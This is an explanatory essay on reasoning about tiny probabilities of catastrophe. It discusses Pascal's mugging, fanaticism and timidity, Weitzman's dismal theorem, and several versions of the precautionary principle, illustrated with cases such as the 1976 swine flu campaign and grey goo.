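Bostrom (2009), in a dialogue also called *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts it, so the mugger claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise he makes. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can expect 100 days in return for giving up one, and he hands over the wallet. If he had said 1 in 10³⁰, the mugger could have offered 10³² days, with the same expected surplus.

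Pascal may have erred by naming a probability before hearing how much the mugger would promise. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) consider a probability that falls as the promise grows. Pascal puts the chance of receiving *x* days at 1/(10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)), so no single promise is worth even a millionth of a day. The mugger then claims that his boss has 2ˣ companions silently making the same promise, and the expected value again has no limit. Pascal can choose a probability that falls faster still, but his only reason for choosing it is to avoid handing over his wallet.

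The probability assigned to a hazard should be that of the full claim, including the number of deaths. A claim that something will kill 10⁵² people can be much less likely than a claim that it will kill 1,000. It is easy to overlook this when setting the probability. An analyst may give a theory a one-in-a-billion chance because they feel that nobody can be more than 99.9999999% sure it is wrong, and only then multiply by the claimed number of deaths.

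### A choice between three bad options

Other theories besides expected value also lead to such results. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and otherwise nothing. He then keeps offering similar trades. Each one multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.999, so after *n* trades the person has a 0.999ⁿ chance of 10ⁿ years.

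| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for comparing gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

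- **Recklessness:** for any certain benefit, however good, and any chance, however small, there is a prize large enough to make the gamble better.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in the chance of winning it.
- **Non-transitive preference:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, the devil can always offer a prize large enough to make the next trade an improvement. If the theory's preferences are also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless. Non-transitive preferences avoid recklessness, but they lead to the same circular choices as some rules for ignoring small probabilities.

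Timidity may seem sensible for one's own life, since it is hard to care about the difference between 10¹⁰⁰ years and 10¹⁰¹. In *Summary*, a short account of the paradox, Francis finds timidity much harder to accept when the tickets save other people's lives. If each new ticket saves ten times as many people with almost the same probability, refusing one at any stage seems wrong. For catastrophes, timidity means accepting any increase in the size of a disaster in return for a slight drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than timidity about benefits.

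Recklessness also has drawbacks. A reckless person would give up any finite benefit for the smallest chance of an infinite one, so a reckless screening rule would rank stories about eternal torment above every earthly hazard. A reckless person would also value the St Petersburg game above any prize it can pay, so whatever they won, they would trade it for another game.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who are undecided between the theories will also make reckless choices if they have even a small degree of belief in a reckless theory and compare theories by expected utility, a standard method of weighing outcomes by their probability. The enormous values in the reckless theory dominate the comparison, just as the mugger's promise does.

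### The defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers accept recklessness, which they usually call fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), begins with a donor who can use $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to pay for research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to exist in the distant future. Wilkinson argues that the second option can be better however small the chance is, and that the same holds if the number of minds is finite but large enough.

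His first point is that people have poor instincts about small probabilities. In one experiment, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1 million. In another, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are good evidence that people neglect risks of 1 in 100, but weaker evidence about chances of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which people might be right to ignore even if they do so for bad reasons.

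Wilkinson also argues that multiplying every outcome by the same number should not change which option is better. Suppose no prize with a one-in-a-million chance is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some prize at those odds is better than saving one life, then multiplying both options by 1,000 makes the prize no longer better, which violates this principle. If no prize at those odds is better than even the smallest certain benefit, there must be a sudden break somewhere between one in a million and certainty, where people would give up 10¹⁰⁰ lives to raise the chance of saving a single life by an imperceptible amount.

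A further argument is that if additional happy lives become less valuable as the total approaches some upper limit, the value of saving lives today depends on how many happy people have already lived. A government would then need to consult Egyptologists before choosing a health policy, even though it cannot affect the ancient Egyptians. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this argument against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

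Monton objects that people do not live long enough to win such gambles. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns the whole world, where many people make gambles and the results can average out. That is a good reply when the chance of success is one in a million, but not when it is far smaller. A funder that backed 1,000 independent projects a year, each with a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of success, would wait about 10¹⁷ years on average for its first success, several million times the age of the universe.

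Wilkinson's arguments show that rejecting fanaticism is harder to defend than it first appears. But they compare gambles whose probabilities are given, so they do not show that Pascal should hand over his wallet. Pascal has to invent his probabilities, and an error of a few orders of magnitude could change the decision.

### Bounded value and many muggers

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to say that value has an upper limit. A prize of 1,000 quadrillion happy days might then be worth barely more than one of a million, and the mugger could not raise his offer enough to overcome Pascal's doubts. The cost is that people near the limit must make strange choices. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a coin:

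| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, option A is better, because one second of misery outweighs a 10⁷⁰-fold increase in happy life.

Limiting how high an outcome can score does not remove the high priority of tiny changes in extinction risk, as Tarsney points out. The limit prevents the stakes from growing forever, but the difference between extinction and a very good future can still cover most of the scale. Suppose the limit is 100, a very good future scores 99.99, and extinction scores zero. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million adds about 0.0001. Saving one life for certain in a world that already scores 99.99 might add much less, since all possible improvements to that world together add less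 than 0.01.

Hiller and Hasan prefer to keep ordinary expected value and look for possibilities that Pascal overlooked. For example, another magician might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this is less likely than the mugger's story, so the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to only one of them. The mugger's request also makes his story less believable, because someone who could create quadrillions of happy days would hardly need 10 livres.

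Hansson applied the same reasoning to the possibility that an action leads to war. It lets us dismiss many invented hazards. For example, a radio signal might provoke an unknown force, but so might silence. The reasoning does not apply when we know whether an action is more likely to raise or lower the risk. Hiller and Hasan give the example of driving, which is more likely to worsen climate change than to reduce it, so the driver should count the small expected harm.

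This answer is hard to apply because people have to judge whether two unlikely possibilities really balance, often with almost no evidence. If 10³⁰ lives are at stake and one possibility is more likely than the other by only 1 in 10²⁰, the difference is still 10¹⁰ expected lives. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, makes the problem harder with a mugger whose argument involves no magic. He asks for a pint of beer and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of Balfour's possibilities cancel out, but they do not claim that all do.

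Another approach is to distrust the calculation. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. This advice is especially useful for ranking proposals. If the estimates for 1,000 proposals contain large random errors, the top-ranked proposals will tend to be overestimated. A funder should therefore expect the highest estimates to fall after a careful check, and should reduce them in advance when the evidence is weak. But the funder cannot work out the size of the reduction from the estimates alone, and with stakes of 10⁵² lives, even a very large reduction may make no difference.

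### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists ran into the same problem while studying climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called a "dismal theorem". He asked how much people today should give up to add a little consumption in a future that climate change may have made much poorer.

An extra dollar is worth more to somebody poor. Economists often assume that if consumption falls to a fraction *c* of today's level, the value of an extra dollar rises to 1/*c*² times its value today, although the exponent varies. The expected value of a dollar saved for the future is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability. The result depends heavily on how quickly the probabilities fall as the outcomes get worse. The table compares two made-up sets of probabilities. The first has a "fat tail", which means that its probabilities fall slowly.

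| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Fat tail: chance | Added to the sum | Thin tail: chance | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 | about 6 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 8,100 | about 120 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 25,600 | about 3,900 | 1 in 10³² | 10⁻²⁴ |

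With the thin tail, everything after the first row is negligible, but with the fat tail each row adds more than the one before, so the sum has no limit. In that case, people today should apparently give up almost everything they have to protect the future against outcomes that will probably never happen.

Weitzman argued that analysts with little data should expect fat tails. Even if the true probabilities have a thin tail, scientists must estimate how widely the outcomes vary, and they cannot rule out that the variation is much greater than it looks. Extreme outcomes are rare, so evidence about them accumulates slowly. He roughly estimated a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C. Those probabilities are too high to be Pascalian, but the theorem gives unlimited weight to even more extreme outcomes that are much less likely.

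The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People would then pay almost any price to remove even the tiniest chance of total ruin, which they plainly do not do. Nordhaus added that the argument also applies to asteroids, engineered organisms and many other threats, and society cannot spend everything on each of them. Finally, governments can learn as the climate warms and cut emissions further, so a catastrophe would require both bad luck with the climate and a failure of policy.

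Weitzman accepted that the calculation needs some limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, and he did not think society should spend everything on the climate. But he observed that the answer depends on where analysts put that limit. In the table, the fat-tailed sum is about 7 if they stop after two rows, 131 after three and 4,000 after four. Economists have not agreed on where to stop, and the decision is again a choice between timidity and recklessness.

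He also denied that the list of comparable threats was endless. He named only a handful, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, and thought each might deserve its own rough estimate. He considered climate change more serious than any of these, but admitted that he was relying on little more than intuition.

Better evidence can make a tail thinner. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very probably cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, a narrower range than in its earlier reports. The narrower range reduces the importance of the extreme outcomes that worried Weitzman, though it does not refute the theorem.

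### The chance of making a difference

People often defend research on unlikely catastrophes by pointing out that everyone acts on small probabilities. Airline pilots practise for an engine failure just after take-off, though most will never have one. Astronomers track asteroids, and citizens vote in national elections that one ballot will almost certainly not decide. These habits are good evidence that acting on a one-in-a-million chance can be prudent, but they are weak evidence about how to treat the 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise, which is 10 billion times smaller.

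People who make this defence can also confuse the chance that a catastrophe happens with the chance that a particular contribution prevents it. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that only the second chance determines whether a case is a Pascal's mugging. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) In his example, God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that handing over the wallet makes any difference is tiny, so this is still a mugging.

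Thornley is right that a high probability of disaster does not by itself justify a contribution. But the probability of disaster limits the probability that a contribution will prevent it. Nobody can have a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing something that has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If a contribution removes a fraction *f* of a risk *P*, its chance of preventing the disaster is *P* × *f*, which is tiny if either the risk or the fraction is tiny.

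The same distinction applies to the everyday examples. The voting example concerns the second probability, the chance that one vote changes the result. In the pilot example, the relevant figure is how much one more training session reduces the chance of a crash, though it is easy to quote the overall chance instead. That reduction is even smaller, but most passengers would still want the pilot to attend.

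Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to avoid the charge, partly because almost anyone can reach a president or the head of an AI company through a few acquaintances. This is weak evidence, because millions of people have equally short chains of acquaintances, many of them want different things, and they cannot all have a large influence on the same decision.

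Tarsney questions whether voters and researchers face tiny probabilities. A candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without someone's vote and a 50.00001% chance with it. The difference is tiny, but neither probability is. A theory that ignores improbable outcomes may therefore still give weight to one more vote, or to a slight reduction in a substantial risk of extinction.

He also shows what can happen to somebody who always prefers a small certain benefit to a slight reduction in risk. Suppose a government makes 1,000 decisions, each of which saves one life for certain but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 1,001 people. The chances are arranged so that exactly one of the disasters will happen once the government has made them all, just as one ticket in a raffle must win. Each decision looks reasonable if the government ignores such a small chance, but together they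 are certain to save 1,000 lives and lose 1,001.

Tarsney's argument rules out always refusing such reductions, but he does not think it proves that people must always accept them. He suggests a middle position, in which a certain benefit and a tiny change in probability can compete without either having to be the better option. This avoids the guaranteed loss if people remember their earlier choices and stop before the last step. A research council could adopt this position, but it would then need another reason to prefer one proposal to another.

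### One researcher and a whole programme

A numerical example shows the difference between a single contribution and a whole programme. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and that 10,000 researchers working their whole careers could reduce its probability by a tenth. Each career costs $6 million, so the programme costs $60 billion. The table shows the result for two initial probabilities over the century, divided equally among the researchers.

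| | Initial risk of 1 in 100 | Initial risk of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the programme prevents the catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Average share of one researcher | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| Expected lives saved by the programme | 8 million | 800 |
| Expected lives saved by one researcher | 800 | 0.08 |
| Cost per expected life saved | $7,500 | $75 million |

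In the first column, each researcher has only a 1-in-10-million chance of making the difference. A funder who ignores chances below one in a million would reject each of the 10,000 researchers but accept the programme as a whole. The cost per life is the same either way, so the funder gains nothing by judging the researchers separately.

In the second column, the programme is a poor use of money by ordinary standards, and the funder can reject it without any special rule about small probabilities. But if the funder counts 10⁵² future lives, the programme would save 10⁴⁵ lives in expectation, and its cost would no longer matter. The case is Pascalian because of the size of the claimed stakes, so a funder can test a proposal by leaving out the largest estimates of future population and checking whether it is still worthwhile.

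The equal shares are a simplification, because the first few researchers may find the easiest answers and the last may add almost nothing. An average therefore overstates the value of joining a crowded field and probably understates the value of starting a neglected one.

Small contributions also add up only if there is good reason to think the whole programme could work. Voters know that their votes together decide the election. But if 10,000 people give their wallets to the same mugger, their combined chance of a reward is hardly better than one person's, because every payment depends on the same unlikely story. A funder should therefore estimate the chance that the whole programme would succeed before estimating how much one more grant would add to it.

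## The precautionary principle as a screening rule

Ranking hazards by expected value requires a probability for each one, and nobody has a reliable figure for most speculative catastrophes. Governments adopted the precautionary principle for situations like this. Under this principle, popularly summarized as "better safe than sorry," people should guard against a possible harm before scientists have proved that it will happen. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) traces its use in international law to a 1985 treaty on the ozone layer. Many directives have cited it since, often in different words.

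### Three adjustable parts

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has the same three parts, which *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out. The damage condition specifies how bad the harm must be, the knowledge condition specifies how strong the evidence must be, and the remedy specifies the response. In the Rio wording, the damage must be serious or irreversible, the evidence can fall short of certainty by an unstated amount, and the response is any cost-effective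 measure.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in the United States in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it calls for precautions, while the Rio wording only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company can therefore comply with the Rio wording without taking any precautions, as long as it does not give scientific uncertainty as its reason.

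The table applies four made-up versions of the principle to two accepted hazards and to the radio signal that might provoke an unknown force. The second and third rows each differ from the first in one part, and the fourth differs from the third only in the response.

| Harm required | Evidence required | Response | Reactor accident | Supervolcanic eruption | Radio signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
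| 1,000 deaths | None | Study | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 1 million deaths | None | Study | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 1,000 deaths | A known mechanism | Study | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 1,000 deaths | A known mechanism | Ban the activity | Passes | Nothing to ban | Fails |

The Wingspread version of the principle applies only when an "activity" threatens harm, so read literally, it excludes asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, however dangerous they are. A research screen therefore needs wording that also covers natural threats.

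Many people would also require less evidence for worse harms. Carter and Peterson (2014) point out in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* that somebody then has to decide how bad the harm is. An environmental agency may consider the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species severe, while a construction company that wants to build there does not. If the most worried person decides, almost every harm counts as severe. This problem is serious for local environmental disputes but smaller for catastrophes that could kill millions, since few people would call those minor.

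### The objection that precaution forbids itself

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that a strong version of the principle forbids every option. If a government stops building nuclear power stations because one might have a serious accident, the country may burn more coal and gas, which pollute the air and warm the climate. A rule that prohibits any choice that might cause serious harm therefore forbids both building the stations and refusing to build them.

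Manson makes a similar objection to versions of the principle that call for precautions whenever a catastrophe is possible. He compares them to Pascal's argument for believing in God, which loses its force if God might punish people who believe out of caution. Any precaution might likewise cause a catastrophe in some way nobody has thought of.

These objections are much weaker against a research screen than against a rule that responds to threats with bans, because bans have side effects. A government can study reactor accidents and air pollution at the same time, and neither study makes the other hazard worse. Some research is itself dangerous, such as experiments that make viruses more contagious, but most is not. The main difficulty for a research screen is that a strong version approves far more studies than anyone can pay for.

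### Choosing by the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the objection by limiting when the principle applies. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his version as using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin often gives foolish advice. Suppose one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5. But if things have a 99% chance of going well, the expected values are 6.99 and 14.9. Gardiner therefore uses maximin only under four conditions:

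1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

He thinks this fits the purchase of insurance, where people give up a little money to avoid ruin.

The American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976 is a good test. That January, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Health officials also believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic.

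The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign seemed to meet all four conditions for applying maximin. Nobody had a reliable probability, a repeat of the 1918 pandemic would have been unacceptable, and experts considered it realistic. Vaccine for the whole population would cost $135 million, while the milder pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States $7 billion. Applying maximin therefore meant vaccinating everyone, which President Ford's government tried to do.

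The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the campaign over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Roughly one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000 developed it, compared with fewer than one in a million others. At that rate, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have led to 1,000 to 2,000 cases.

This outcome does not prove the decision wrong, since the 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans, but it does reveal a weakness in the rule. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and none became seriously ill. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. These results made a repeat of 1918 less likely, but maximin ignores likelihood once an outcome counts as realistic. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing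 it until the virus reappeared. The worst case was more severe under that plan, because an epidemic might spread faster than the vaccine, so maximin would reject the plan however small that danger became.

### Keeping the response in proportion

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, adjusts the three parts to fit one another. He calls this proportionality and divides it into two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not forbid a precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that meets the first requirement. To find a suitable version, people first decide what level of safety they want, then relax the standard of evidence as far as they can without making the principle forbid its own precautions.

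In the 1970s, American scientists found that nitrites, which producers add to bacon and other cured meats, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. A version of the precautionary principle that prohibited any food practice with a plausible risk of death would therefore have prohibited both using nitrites and banning them.

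American officials found a better answer in 1978, when they required producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, that hinders the formation of the cancer-causing substances. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of those substances. The industry eventually cut the residual nitrite in cured meat to a fifth of its former level without weakening the protection against botulism. This response meets Steel's consistency requirement, and it was probably much cheaper than giving up cured meat.

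Proportionality is useful when there is a range of possible responses, as there was here, but less useful for choosing research topics. Steel lowers the standard of evidence until the response itself becomes a threat. Most studies are harmless, so his method could lower the standard for a study almost to nothing. A funder would still need another way to reject a study of the radio signal.

### A version for catastrophes only

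Sunstein rejects the strong principle but has proposed a narrower one for catastrophic harm, beginning with *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under this principle, governments should count the full expected loss from even a very unlikely catastrophe. They may also pay somewhat more than that to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. They have to consider what a precaution costs and whether it creates other catastrophic risks. If nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein thinks it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

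This version works well for asteroids. The expected loss from an object more than 5 kilometres wide is about 400 lives a year, assuming an impact would kill everyone. At $2 million per life, a government could spend up to $800 million a year to remove the risk completely, plus an extra amount as insurance. The government would have to be careful about deflection, because a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it, as the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994. A telescope search doesn't have this drawback and passes easily.

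But astronomers can estimate the probability of an impact, so ordinary expected value would have supported the search anyway. Sunstein's version adds only the insurance premium. For a hazard without a usable probability, it uses the worst case instead, and people again have to decide which worst cases are realistic.

### What Stefánsson proved

Even a careful version of the principle can conflict with the ordinary trade-offs that people make between safety and other goods. Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved this for two plausible versions. In a later paper, *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, he restates the assumptions in plainer terms:

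- **Some trade-offs are acceptable.** A large enough improvement in ordinary prospects can make up for at least some increase in the chance of a catastrophe.
- **Preferences do not go in circles.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- **Grouping makes no difference.** The principle gives the same answer whether people consider decisions one at a time or together.

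No version that Stefánsson considers can satisfy all three. Suppose a government will accept an extra one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in return for a useful new chemical, but will never accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance, whatever the benefit. Companies propose 1,000 such chemicals. Approving each one looks better than stopping, so approving all 1,000 should be better than approving none. But together they add about one in a thousand to the chance of catastrophe, which the government won't accept, so its preferences are circular. It could instead judge the chemicals as a group, but that means rejecting a set of chemicals it would accept one at a time. To apply the principle safely, officials would have to remember every past decision and foresee every future one.

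The proof does not show which assumption to give up. Stefánsson notes that people who think rationality requires the conditions may conclude that the principle is irrational. Others may reject one of the conditions or avoid using the principle in situations like this.

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches reject the trade-off assumption. In their version of the precautionary principle, the best option is always the one with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and ordinary costs and benefits only break ties. A policy with a 999 in a million risk of catastrophe is therefore better than one with a 1,000 in a million risk, even if the riskier one would end world poverty.

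Stefánsson thinks this makes tiny differences far too important. He imagines a government about to decide against a lockdown during an epidemic. Its advisers agree on the largest number of patients who might need intensive care, which is just below the level that counts as a catastrophe. An unreliable expert then predicts one more patient. If there is any chance that he is right, no economic benefit can justify avoiding the lockdown.

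The government could make the boundary vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable number into a catastrophe. But then it can approve a series of slightly riskier and more profitable policies, each better than the one before, until it reaches one that is clearly worse than the first. If it refuses to choose whenever the boundary is unclear, it may be unable to permit either option.

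Bartha and DesRoches reply that absolute priority can still be a good working rule when nobody can specify the probabilities precisely. Stefánsson accepts that it may sometimes give better results in practice than trying to calculate expected value. But it would be a poor rule for a research budget, because the funder would have to pay for anything that might slightly reduce the chance of catastrophe before spending money on malaria.

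### Why the principle needs a lower limit

Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, replied that nature had already produced equivalent collisions many times. Stefánsson considers the critics almost certainly mistaken but doubts that anyone could be 100% sure. A principle that forbids any action with a chance of causing extinction would therefore have stopped the experiment, whatever its benefits.

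Ordinary activities have the same problem, because almost anything might lead to a disaster. Carter and Peterson report wide agreement that a reasonable version of the principle has to exclude sufficiently unlikely harms. That requires a probability cutoff, which raises the familiar disputes about where to put it. In the collider example, one more dissenting professor could raise the estimated probability from just below the cutoff to just above it.

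Some versions of the principle require a threat to be plausible instead of setting a minimum probability. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem discusses one that applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity could lead to a catastrophe. The philosopher Resnik defends a similar condition. He wants scientific arguments for the threat, such as an analogy with known cases or a good fit with existing knowledge, but adds that a plausible threat can still be extremely improbable.

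This is a better way to exclude the radio signal, whose supporters cannot describe the unknown force or how it would act. But plausibility also comes in degrees. The principle covers almost everything if the standard is very low, and Turner and Hartzell warn that if it is very high, the principle no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it. Scientists need ways to judge the evidence for a possible catastrophe before anyone can decide how much evidence is enough.

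The reliability of the evidence complicates this further. Carter and Peterson imagine an estimate, with only a 1% chance of being correct, that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer. They see no satisfactory way to combine the two numbers. Multiplying them gives 1 in 100 billion, so the doubt seems to make the substance safer, but this leaves out the 99% chance that the estimate is wrong. If the true risk in that case were 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would also be about 1 in 1,000. It is harder to deal with the fact that analysts rarely know what the risk would be if their estimate were wrong.

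### How often caution is a false alarm

Critics of the precautionary principle often argue that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this claim in a review for the European Environment Agency, building on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, a 2007 paper they wrote with a third author. They searched the literature for terms such as "false alarms" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called an unnecessary precaution. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics.

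Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk was not real. They checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, then national ones, and then research papers if neither was available.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
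| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were the warning label required on saccharin in the United States, the swine flu campaign, American officials' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 because of a crop disease. The swine flu campaign did by far the most harm to health and cost more than $200 million, including lawsuits.

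Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. Their review does show that many of the critics' favourite examples are bad ones. But the 88 cases were ones that critics had chosen to complain about, not a representative sample of precautions, so the 4 false alarms among them can't be used to estimate how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. The critics may have missed many small, forgotten regulations that were just as unnecessary.

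The strict definition also keeps the number of false alarms low because it excludes the 32 unsettled cases, some of which may turn out to be false alarms. If half of those cases proved to be harmless things that governments had regulated, the total would rise from 4 to 20. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

They also say that false alarms are few compared with misses, but the evidence for this is weak. The agency's first collection of case studies contained only misses. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions and received none they considered suitable. Most of the cases across both collections are also misses, as expected, because the agency had set out to learn from ignored warnings.

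The review is even less informative about research screens, because it does not count a decision to study a risk as regulation. A government could have paid for hundreds of pointless studies without adding to the total. Hansen and Tickner also claim that more research could not have prevented any of the four false alarms. This is doubtful for swine flu. The experiments on volunteers and monkeys had already suggested that the virus was mild, and the scientists running the campaign knew about the British results. Larger trials might have persuaded them to store the vaccine and wait.

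## Rules that judge the evidence for a catastrophe

A funder can judge how strong the evidence for a hazard is even when nobody can reliably estimate its probability, but there is no standard way to do this. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction, Cremer and Kemp (2021) write that the field has yet to work out how to compare risks with different amounts of evidence. The available methods range from a philosopher's five-step procedure to simple requirements, such as a precedent or agreement among experts.

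### Hansson's five steps

The five-step procedure from *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) deals with mere possibility arguments, which rest only on the fact that something could happen.

1. Look for other possibilities, including ones that point the opposite way.
2. Examine them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply two symmetry tests, the test of alternative effects and the test of alternative causes.
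4. Judge how serious the surviving possibilities are. They are more serious if they are new, have no limit in space or time, or interfere with complex systems.
5. Imagine looking back from each possible future, and choose an action that people could defend in all of them.

In 1986, for example, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control and consume all living things, a danger known as grey goo. Suppose a government is deciding whether to ban nanotechnology, pay for a study of grey goo or do nothing.

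Officials would first collect other possibilities. Similar machines might clean up pollution or make goods very cheaply, and a ban might drive the research into secret laboratories. This step guards against two mistakes Hansson describes: considering only the possibilities somebody has already raised, and picking the ones that support one's own view. He noticed that enthusiasts and critics of nanotechnology both saw the uncertainty in each other's predictions and played it down in their own.

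Scientists would then examine the claims. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible, because their "fingers" would be too big and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix explained that nanotechnology factories would not need machines that roam freely and copy themselves. Grey goo was therefore unlikely to arise by accident, leaving the more specific fear that somebody might build it on purpose.

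Under the next test, that of alternative effects, a bad possibility no longer counts against a technology if a good one is at least as plausible and important. Hansson's example is a brain implant that might let someone control another person's behaviour but might also let disabled people move and feel their bodies again. Grey goo passes this test because cheaper goods and cleaner rivers would not make up for the end of life on Earth.

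To apply the test of alternative causes, officials consider whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the technology. Some people feared a "nano divide" between those with access to nanotechnology and those without it. Hansson points out that any useful new technology could create such a divide, so it is no reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular. For grey goo, the result depends on who is deciding. If one small country bans the research and all the others continue, the danger is about the same, so the risk of grey goo gives that country little reason for a ban. It is still a reason for a treaty that binds every country.

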